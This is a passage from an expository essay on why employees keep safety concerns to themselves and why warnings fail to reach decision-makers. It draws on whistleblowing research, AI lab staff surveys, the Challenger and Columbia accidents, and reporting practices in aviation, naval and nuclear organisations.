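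An anonymous form would lower the engineer's risk, but it might make reporting seem even more futile if nobody could write back to her. A company that promptly fixes every broken tool may get many reports of broken tools and still never hear about the label.

A supervisor who is visibly open to input may help with both problems. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* describes three studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers. People who felt they had little power were more likely to withhold concerns. This tendency was considerably weaker when they saw their supervisor as open.

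### What speaking up is worth to the engineer

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to an expected-value calculation. For the engineer, it could use three quantities: *p*, the chance that speaking up gets the test rerun; *H*, the value she puts on the harm that a rerun would avert, allowing for the chance that the final model would have passed anyway; and *C*, the personal cost she expects. Speaking up is worthwhile to her if

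*p* × *H* > *C*

In this invented example, *H* is 100. The engineer thinks there is only a 10% chance anyone will listen, and she puts her own loss from speaking up at 12. Speaking up is worth 10 − 12 = −2 to her, so she stays quiet. A colleague on another team has found a similar problem. Her manager listens 80% of the time, but she would have to leave the country if she lost her job, so she puts her loss at 88. Speaking up is worth 80 − 88 = −8 to her, so she stays quiet too.

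| | The engineer | Her colleague on a visa |
|---|---|---|
| Value of speaking up now | −2 | −8 |
| If the chance of a hearing rises by 5 percentage points | **+3** | −3 |
| If the personal cost falls by a tenth | −0.8 | **+0.8** |

The engineer speaks up if the company becomes five percentage points more likely to listen. That increase is worth 5 to both women, because both put the harm at 100, but it is not enough for her colleague. The colleague speaks up only if the company reduces the personal penalty for doing so by a tenth, which is worth 8.8 to her but only 1.2 to the engineer.

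Improving people's chance of being heard therefore matters most when the harm is large and they have a moderate amount to lose, while reducing what they stand to lose matters most when speaking up could ruin them or the harm looks minor. For example, if the engineer thought the last round of training had barely changed the model and put *H* at 20, the extra five percentage points would be worth only 1 to her.

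This result depends on what counts as a modest change. If both quantities change by the same percentage, reducing what someone stands to lose by speaking up always does more than raising her chance of a hearing, because a person who is staying quiet has more to lose than she expects to gain. But the chance of a hearing can have much more room to improve. If a company promised the engineer a written answer within two days, her 10% chance of a hearing might triple, which is a 200% increase, while what she stands to lose can fall by at most 100%.

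People don't calculate this neatly. Milliken and colleagues note that frightened people tend to overestimate the danger, and someone following an unspoken rule may not weigh anything up. The quantities also affect one another. If the engineer's warning is wrong and she gets a reputation for raising false alarms, the chance that anyone listens to her next warning will fall, which is part of the harm she risks by giving the first one.

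The fear is not always exaggerated, though. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, in 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases where the facts were unclear. At least 43% had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. They spoke up anyway, and at least 87% seem to have had moral reasons, which in the engineer's terms would mean a very high *H*. But these are famous cases in which the person eventually succeeded in reporting something, and the study has no comparable sample of people who never spoke. The risks of an ordinary conversation with the head of testing are presumably much lower.

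### Software engineers and AI ethics staff

Two studies from 2023 looked specifically at technology workers, drawing on experiences from before the current generation of AI models. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people in mid-2022 about ethical concerns with software they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them. Because the participants volunteered, their accounts illustrate how people get stuck but can't be used to estimate how many do.

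How well companies received a warning depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a problem in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several high-profile crane accidents, so the company investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry error. On another project, the same engineer objected to rounding down map coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. An employee at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the whole business model: "It's not really a concern you can raise." The wrong version label falls between these cases, because it is a simple error but correcting it could delay the launch.

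Personal circumstances also mattered, including some that no employer controls. One interviewee could afford to act because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Another said that Indian workers on American H-1B visas often have very little time to find a new job if they lose their job, before they have to leave the country.

Some participants found that a friendly boss made it harder to speak up. One was glad to work remotely because he felt less connected to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. This complicates the usual advice that managers should be approachable, since an employee's reluctance to hurt a boss she likes may be as strong as the fear of making a boss angry.

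IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers by the research firm RIWI. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". The second figure is weaker evidence of silence, because some of those developers might object before building the feature, and others might see nothing wrong with it.

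AI ethics staff should find it easier to speak up, because finding problems is their job. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

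Participants described both fear and a sense of futility. Product teams were mostly agreeable, but product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. One intern had to find concrete evidence that a safeguard would cost the company less than doing nothing. He compared this to predicting the future, and never saw evidence that strong while he worked there. He also had three bosses in three months. Another employee expected to be the one who would spot a problem around launch and have to blow the whistle. He realised "there were really no protections in place for me", so he left his company.

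Some ethics workers found ways to make speaking up less futile. One rarely used words like "ethics" or "fairness" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This is sensible when addressing the concern also improves the product, but an engineer would struggle to present a week's delay as an improvement.

### Staff at the leading AI companies

Evidence from frontier AI companies is more recent and thinner. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a firm that had written a report on AI risk for the US State Department, described the worries of employees at leading AI laboratories. Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag*, a brief summary of the findings, reports that these employees feared losing influence if they spoke out. This fear is partly about futility too, since an employee who loses influence is less likely to be heard next time. Keeping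 quiet to save influence for a more important concern can be reasonable, but only if the employee eventually uses it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders, reported similar worries in *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025). One insider expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and it was campaigning for more openness, so these accounts are evidence that such fears exist, but not that they are common. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that shared financial rewards and confidentiality agreements may also lead staff to censor themselves.

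*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports on a study of AI workers who kept their safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared damage to their reputations. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had expressed a similar fear two decades earlier.

Better evidence may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, and AIWI plans to publish a report. AIWI advises people to answer on a personal device, but the most frightened employees may not answer, which would make the companies look safer than they are.

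People who have kept quiet can also start speaking up quickly. Six employees told The Irish Times that after the Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026, AI staff at several companies began urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards were in place. Many had apparently held these views for some time. Worldwide attention to the resignation may have persuaded them that executives would now listen, or they may have felt safer because so many colleagues were saying the same thing.

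## Why do warnings that are given fail to change decisions?

An engineer who speaks up still depends on other people to pass her warning on, believe it and act. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009), a dissertation on troubled software projects, describes managers who don't hear bad news, ignore it or overrule it. All three happened at NASA before the space shuttle accidents that killed all seven people aboard Challenger in 1986 and all seven aboard Columbia in 2003. The investigators published a detailed record of what engineers had said, to whom, and what answer they got.

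### The night before Challenger's launch

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two booster rockets in sections and sealed the joints against hot gas with rubber O-rings. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past the main seal on that flight.

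According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, passed the concern to Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters. In a first teleconference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into and decided not to tell Aldrich.

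The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold hardens the rubber, so it would be slow to close the gap. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He had inspected the boosters from the 53°F flight and found the grease between the O-rings black with soot. Someone asked him to quantify his concern. He couldn't, although he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal at 75°F. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, still recommended against launching below 53°F.

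George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch, though he would not launch against it. At some point that evening Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. A senior vice-president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody answered. The next morning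 a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

### What reached the people who decided

The warning lost most of its content on the way up.

| Speakers | Listener | What they said about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 8:45 p.m. | Marshall's managers | Don't launch below 53°F, because cold seals may not close in time |
| Thiokol's managers, 11 p.m. | Marshall's managers | The cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive, so launch |
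| Mulloy and Reinartz, about 11:30 p.m. | Aldrich | Nothing (they discussed ice and the ships that would recover the boosters) |
| Mulloy and Reinartz, about 5 a.m. | William Lucas, Marshall's director | Some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold, but everyone now agreed there was no problem |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of loss *structural secrecy*. Specialisation and hierarchy strip warnings of detail, even when nobody means to hide anything. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of her book for people working on patient safety, describes knowledge scattered among silos and a habit of secrecy within them that made the problem worse.

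Mulloy said nothing to Aldrich because he considered the seals a matter for his own level of management, which had settled it, and because no launch rule had been broken. Lucas didn't tell Aldrich either, because he was not part of that reporting line. An ice crew with an infrared thermometer measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of the right-hand booster that morning but didn't report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, later told the commission's chairman that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

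The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. They probably would have hesitated, since none of them had defended the seals in earlier reviews. But their claim, made after seven deaths, that they would have stopped the launch is not very strong evidence, and they would have heard the same incomplete data that failed to persuade managers at Marshall.

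### How damage came to look normal

By 1986 NASA had been flying with damaged seals for years. The Rogers Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

After the accident, Aldrich traced part of this change in the paperwork. A review before a 1984 flight gave figures for O-ring erosion and recorded limited concern. A review in early 1985 only referred back to those figures. Later reviews noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The booster project didn't class erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's office. After worse damage in 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row.

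Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers kept making repairs, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to accept the risk.

But 24 safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). None of the 24 had launched in such cold, either.

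Vaughan rejects the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the danger. Boisjoly's testimony gives her some support, because the main chart he showed that night also included the reasoning for continuing to fly in normal conditions. The engineers had accepted erosion too, and were objecting to the cold. The Rogers Commission was harsher, concluding that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. One of those managers said Marshall's comments made little difference to him, but another, Lund, said they made him wonder what he had missed. Lund's account suggests that pressure from a customer can change how strong the evidence seems to someone who has no intention of gambling.

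### Who has to prove what

Thiokol's staff ordinarily had to show at a launch review that their boosters were ready, but that evening they were trying to show that the boosters would fail. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the commission. Nobody had announced the change, and he said he didn't notice it until several days after the meeting.

When evidence is uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose everyone in a meeting agrees there is a 20% chance the seals will fail. They will delay if their rule is to launch only when they are 99% sure of safety, but they will launch if their rule is to delay only when they are 99% sure of failure.

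Boisjoly could not have met the second standard, because cold seals do not always fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out to him that five of the joints held even on the flight that exploded.

The engineer with the mislabelled test would be in the same position if the head of testing asked her to prove that the final model is dangerous.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

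Foam insulation had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank since the early flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* records that designers originally considered this dangerous, because parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. People got used to the falling foam, as they had with the O-rings.

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of foam up to 27 inches (69 cm) long struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA teaching case (2013). Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight* recounts that engineers noticed the strike the next morning when they reviewed the launch footage. Some of them wanted pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage.

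*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a news report on the board's findings about the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, lists eight missed opportunities. In the first, four days into the mission, NASA engineer Rodney Rocha sent an e-mail asking whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing, and got no reply. The New York Times (2003) reported that NASA officially withdrew one informal request for images, and that a senior official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003.

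Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, said that she never received a formal request for satellite images and that nobody raised the subject at the team's meetings. Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) adds that she had accepted a hurried analysis led by Boeing. If her account is right, she never heard from the engineers, so she didn't overrule them. But an engineer's concern is just as relevant when it is raised informally, and the chair of a meeting can ask whether anyone has concerns.

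In Senate testimony published by SpaceRef, a NASA representative later said that the imagery agency would have helped if NASA had called the matter urgent, but "we had no basis upon which to determine urgency". The photographs would have provided that basis, but NASA needed evidence of serious damage before it could ask for them.

Asking for images would have caused little disruption compared with postponing a launch, so this failure is harder to excuse than Challenger's. It may not have caused the crew's deaths, though. The journalist Furniss reported that the board's chairman told Congress nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome.

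The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that failures in NASA's organisational system had contributed to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter comparing them, so the board's conclusion is not independent support for her theory.

### Experiments on the listener

Accidents have too many causes to show what makes a manager dismiss a warning, but experiments can change one thing at a time. The information systems researchers Mark Keil and Daniel Robey coined the term *deaf effect* for a decision-maker's failure to act on bad news that someone has clearly reported. They had interviewed auditors whose warnings about failing software projects had been ignored. Some of the auditors had been fired for giving those warnings.

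*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) used a role-play to study the deaf effect, in which decision-makers disregard bad news. Participants read a report of serious trouble with a software project, from an auditor whose credibility was varied, and decided whether to continue. They found the report more relevant when the auditor was more credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed.

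*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a follow-up in which 105 undergraduates played a project leader deciding whether to release a system, as their superiors wanted, or hold it for more testing. They took a warning more seriously when reporting problems was part of the messenger's job, and when they already thought the project was risky. The second result is a problem because a warning is most useful to someone who thinks there is no risk.

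Support from top management may not make a warning more persuasive. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* describes an experiment with 93 postgraduates at a Belgian university, 78 of whom gave usable answers. Some read that an internal auditor was a trusted partner of project teams, and others that he was an opponent who liked to embarrass them. The researchers also varied how strongly top management backed him. On average, the backing made no significant difference. It helped the auditor when participants saw him as an opponent, but may have made him less persuasive when they trusted him, perhaps because people resent a colleague backed by the boss's authority.

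These students were about 23 years old on average, with roughly three months of work experience, and had nothing at stake. The experiments show which details can sway a decision, but not how often real managers ignore warnings.

Some managers discourage warnings before they hear any. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, proposed that managers who doubt their own ability avoid employees' views to protect their egos. According to Fradera (2014), in *What I don't hear can't hurt me*, the first of their two studies surveyed 41 managers at a multinational oil company and 148 of their staff. Staff with less confident managers spoke up less and thought their manager didn't encourage it. Staff silence could also cause the low confidence, since a manager whose staff tell her nothing has good reason to doubt that she is doing well.

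The second study dealt with this by manipulating confidence. The researchers asked 131 working people to imagine managing an airline with a growing number of customer complaints. Some read that they were performing impressively, and others that people were questioning their competence. In the scenario, a maintenance chief interrupts them with a different plan while they are announcing their solution at a meeting. Participants whose competence was questioned thought less of the chief's expertise and were less willing to adopt his plan or consult him again. The difference disappeared when they first did a short writing exercise about their other good qualities, which suggests that defensiveness was the cause.

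Spencer interrupted his boss in public to propose an improvement, not to report a danger. A manager might be more receptive to a private warning about safety, or less receptive if it implied that the manager had already made a mistake.

### The arithmetic of passing it on

A warning can be lost even among good listeners if it has to pass through enough of them. If five people each pass on the engineer's warning intact 80% of the time, it has only a 33% chance of arriving intact, as with the five stages considered earlier. A warning can also arrive incomplete. Lucas received a message about Thiokol's concerns, but the important part was missing.

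Now give her a second route, such as a direct line to a safety reviewer, which works half the time and is independent of the first. The warning is lost only if both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.66

This doubles her chances. Cutting the original chain from five people to two would do almost as much (0.8² = 0.64).

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose half of all warnings concern subjects that frighten people, such as a launch date the chief executive has promised, and the fear affects both routes. The figures below keep each route's average success rate unchanged.

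| | First route | Second route | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe subjects | 60% | 90% | 96% |
| Frightening subjects | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 33% | 50% | 56% |

The second route now adds 23 percentage points on average instead of 33. It adds only 9 for frightening subjects, and many of the warnings the company most needs to hear are probably about those subjects. If the same fear affected both routes so strongly that the first never worked when the second failed, the combined figure would fall to 50%.

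A shared belief, like a shared fear, can block several routes for a warning at once. Aldrich might have learned about the seals from the teleconference or the log of anomalies, but both depended on Marshall's judgement that erosion wasn't serious. He also named two other routes, a set of technical reviews in the summer of 1985 and the budget for new booster casings, but NASA had arranged for both to bypass his office.

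### The managers' side

Managers receive many warnings, and usually nothing goes wrong when they set one aside. On the night before the Challenger launch, McDonald gave three reasons to postpone it: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and seas so rough that the ships meant to recover the boosters were heading for shore. Rockwell, another contractor, was also worried about the ice. Mulloy and Reinartz didn't know to focus on the O-rings, as readers of the record do today.

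Acting on every warning takes a lot of time. Suppose a company receives 200 warnings over several years, two of which would end in disaster if ignored, and acting on each one delays work by a week. Acting on all of them would delay work by 200 weeks, which is worth it only if a disaster is more than 100 times as bad as a week's delay. It may well be that bad if it involves a shuttle crew or a dangerous AI model.

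The company can also investigate each warning before acting on it. If a day's investigation of each is enough to dismiss 180 of them, and the two real ones are among the 20 that remain, the total falls to 340 days. A manager without the resources to act on every warning may still have enough to investigate each one, just as NASA probably had enough to inspect Columbia's wing.

People can also have different consequences in mind when they discuss a warning. Thiokol's engineers first asked for a delay of a few hours. Mulloy was thinking about a permanent rule against launching below 53°F, which could have grounded the shuttle for months. Delaying that one launch while they argued about the rule would have met both concerns.

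### A fair test of "not listening"

A manager who rejects a warning may still have listened to it carefully. To find out whether an organisation listens, researchers would need to record warnings as people gave them, including warnings about problems that never happened. Experts who didn't know the outcomes could then judge which warnings justified a delay or a closer look, given the evidence available and the costs at the time.

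Suppose one company acts on 90% of its well-founded warnings and 80% of its weak ones, and another acts on 60% and 10%. The second company's decisions depend much more on the content of the warnings, even though the first looks more attentive because it acts on a larger share of both kinds. But the second company also fails to act on four in ten well-founded warnings, which could be intolerable if the danger is catastrophic. Researchers need both rates, and some idea of the stakes, before they can conclude that either company ignores warnings.

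They could also check whether a decision changes for reasons unrelated to the danger. By this standard, the finding about credible auditors isn't clear evidence of bad listening, since it makes sense to give less weight to an unreliable source. The finding about gender is better evidence, because an auditor's gender has no bearing on whether a project is failing. The airline study is also good evidence, because participants trusted Spencer's expertise less after reading criticism of their own expertise.

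Marshall's managers pass part of this test. They gave the engineers more than two hours, and Hardy thought the discussion was full and much like those before other flights. The managers complained that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported. But they were less demanding about the evidence for launching. Mulloy relied partly on two tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30°F (−1°C). When the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, asked whether the O-ring had been in an actual joint, he said it had not.

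## What do high-reliability organisations do to bring bad news to the surface?

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail, whereas the most junior sailor on an American aircraft carrier's flight deck can stop the flying without proving anything. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how *high-reliability organisations* such as the carriers manage this. These organisations run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began with the carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them.

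### Stopping the flying

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) often found salutes and formal orders on the aircraft carriers they studied, but events on deck during flight operations can move too fast for a sailor to consult his superiors. Their paper, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reports that even the lowest-ranked sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if he sees sufficient reason. Officers may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they don't penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right.

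*Review-Managing the Unexpected* (McGee's Musings, 2018) retells a case in which a junior crew member lost a tool and reported it. Flying stopped, and the captain rewarded him instead of punishing him.

This rule addresses both of the main reasons people keep quiet. The sailor has less to fear because an honest false alarm has few consequences for him, and speaking up isn't futile because flying stops before anyone has to agree with him.

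Most bad news on an aircraft carrier takes relatively little courage to report. Before each landing, the crew must set four engines to match the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft, so that the cables on deck stop it safely. As many as a dozen people may be listening as others call out and repeat the settings. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words until something doesn't fit. Correcting a wrong number is part of the routine, so a sailor who does it doesn't have to decide whether to raise a concern. By April 1987, USS Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million engine settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

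Some problems on the same ships still went unreported. When someone caught a wrong setting in time, the crew didn't have to report it, so nobody knew how often this happened. It was also apparently much harder to stop a deployment than to stop a landing, which a sailor could do. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit a ship wasn't ready until the situation was serious. One carrier lost two weeks of training to save money and had to finish preparing during a difficult exercise, at visibly higher risk.

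### Five principles and an escaped fire

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned this research into advice for other organisations. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) sets out five principles and illustrates them with a fire crew that had trouble following them.

On the evening of 4 May 2000, firefighters in New Mexico lit a planned fire at Cerro Grande to clear dangerous undergrowth. It burned more actively than expected, and around midnight the man in charge, Mike Powell, sent an exhausted crew down the mountain. At 3 a.m. he asked for 20 fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said he would have to ask a supervisor, who came in at seven. When Powell's team got through again, dispatch staff asked whether they were declaring an escaped fire. Powell's team said they were trying to prevent one, and the staff replied that they couldn't release a crew until the fire had escaped.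 NASA's engineers faced much the same difficulty over the Columbia photographs three years later.

The fire escaped that afternoon. Two days later, high winds drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

| Principle | What people do | What happened at Cerro Grande |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | They treat a small lapse as a possible sign of a bigger fault | Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, but this one went ahead |
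| Reluctance to simplify | They ask how this case differs from earlier ones | Planners reduced the risks to a score weeks earlier and didn't revise it on the day |
| Sensitivity to operations | Managers keep up with what front-line staff are seeing | Officials argued about rules and budgets while the fire grew |
| Commitment to resilience | They keep enough skill and spare capacity to contain errors | The remaining crew had worked for almost 30 hours before relief came |
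| Deference to expertise | Decisions move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank | The dispatcher waited for his supervisor instead of relying on the man at the fire |

The score was also wrong, for a reason similar to the engineer's mislabelled test. Powell had correctly applied a scale he found online, which ran 1–2–3, but the right scale ran 1–3–5. Nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the error. The right scale would have rated the fire as moderate to high complexity, and Powell wasn't qualified to run a high-complexity fire.

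Deferring to experts can also hide bad news. Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, took over from Powell on the Friday morning. Weick and Sutcliffe think others may then have watched the fire less closely, assuming that he would spot anything wrong. According to Roberts, experts take over only in emergencies or when work is moving fast, as in Reason's flexible culture. Someone therefore has to recognise that the situation has changed, and the dispatcher at Cerro Grande did not.

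As with Westrum's examples, hindsight makes this case an illustration of the principles rather than a test of them.

### How a pilot's mistake reaches other pilots

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for passing the details to pilots at other airlines.

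The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect such near misses, but it also punishes pilots who break the rules. It therefore asked NASA, which does not, to run a voluntary and confidential system. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked since April 1976:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation sends NASA a report. It can describe the person's own mistake or a hazard that hasn't yet caused one.
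2. A specialist reads the report and removes anything that could identify the reporter, but keeps the details that matter for safety. NASA returns the slip with the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
3. If the report suggests a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the power to fix it.
4. NASA publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

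The FAA gives limited immunity to pilots who report their own violations. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. The FAA also can't use the report as evidence against the pilot unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

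NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of that month's reports, while controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each. Since the system began, NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports, so most reports are useful mainly for the patterns and lessons that other people find in them.

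The number of reports is a poor guide to safety, as it was with the safety cards on Deepwater Horizon. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* says NASA saw a healthy safety culture in the rise in ASRS reports above 100,000 in 2023, but pilots also file to protect their licences. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) describes a drop in reports to a separate programme, which could mean better flying or less participation.

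The system has two weaknesses in handling individual warnings. NASA doesn't verify the reports and can't order anyone to act on them. Once it has removed a reporter's name, it also can't tell that person what happened next. The newsletter partly makes up for this by showing all reporters that someone reads what they send.

### Teaching juniors to challenge captains

A co-pilot who sees the captain making a mistake has to speak up during the flight, because a report filed after landing comes too late. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. His co-pilot and flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people on board. Investigators blamed the captain for not responding to his crew,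 and also cited the crew's failure to make their concern clear.

Airlines responded with *crew resource management*, training that teaches a flight crew to use everyone's knowledge. NASA says that its reporting system was key to the development of this training around 1979. Junior crew members practise raising a concern in stages, often in a simulator. In one common version, a co-pilot who is worried about fuel would:

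1. ask a question ("How much fuel will we have when we land?");
2. state the danger ("We'll run out if we keep circling");
3. propose an action ("We need to start the approach now");
4. take over, if the captain still doesn't respond and the danger is immediate.

These stages give the co-pilot something to say after a polite hint has failed, and show the captain how to interpret it. If both have learned the same sequence, a co-pilot who reaches the third stage is following the airline's procedure rather than being rude.

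Captains take the training too, and learn to ask for objections and explain their plans. This matters because a well-trained co-pilot may still fly with a captain who won't listen. Dekker and Nyce's objection that junior surgeons need their seniors' recommendations applies less to co-pilots. At large US airlines, promotion to captain depends mostly on seniority, so a co-pilot who annoys one captain has less to lose.

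### Raising concerns in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects nuclear plants to maintain a *safety conscious work environment*, in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC, and managers review the concerns promptly, rank them by importance and report back. Plants typically also have an employee concerns programme, whose staff investigate matters that people don't want to take to their own supervisors.

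In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only an inner lining about 1 cm thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. Signs of trouble had been accumulating for years. Staff had recorded rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and air filters that normally lasted weeks were clogging within days. But staff had grown used to finding dried acid on the lid and believed it did little harm to hot metal. Much of the bad news had therefore already been recorded, as it had been with NASA's damaged O-rings.

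In autumn 2001, after inspectors had found cracks at similar plants, staff at the regulator, the NRC, drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner wanted to wait until its planned refuelling in the spring, and the NRC agreed to a date in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the decision, though the NRC's chairman rejected this. The owner eventually admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information about past inspections. So the NRC's staff needed both honest reports from the plant and a way to challenge their superiors.

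The NRC does have formal procedures for this. It expects employees to discuss disagreements with their supervisor first, which should settle most of them. If it doesn't, they have two main options:

- **Non-concurrence:** someone who helped write or review a document records a disagreement with it before the NRC settles its position.
- **Differing professional opinion:** an employee or contractor challenges a position the NRC has already adopted. Traditionally, a panel that includes someone from the dissenter's own list of names examines the question, a senior manager decides, and the dissenter can appeal.

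Both procedures let an engineer argue that a decision is wrong without claiming that anyone lied or broke a rule, and the NRC has to answer in writing.

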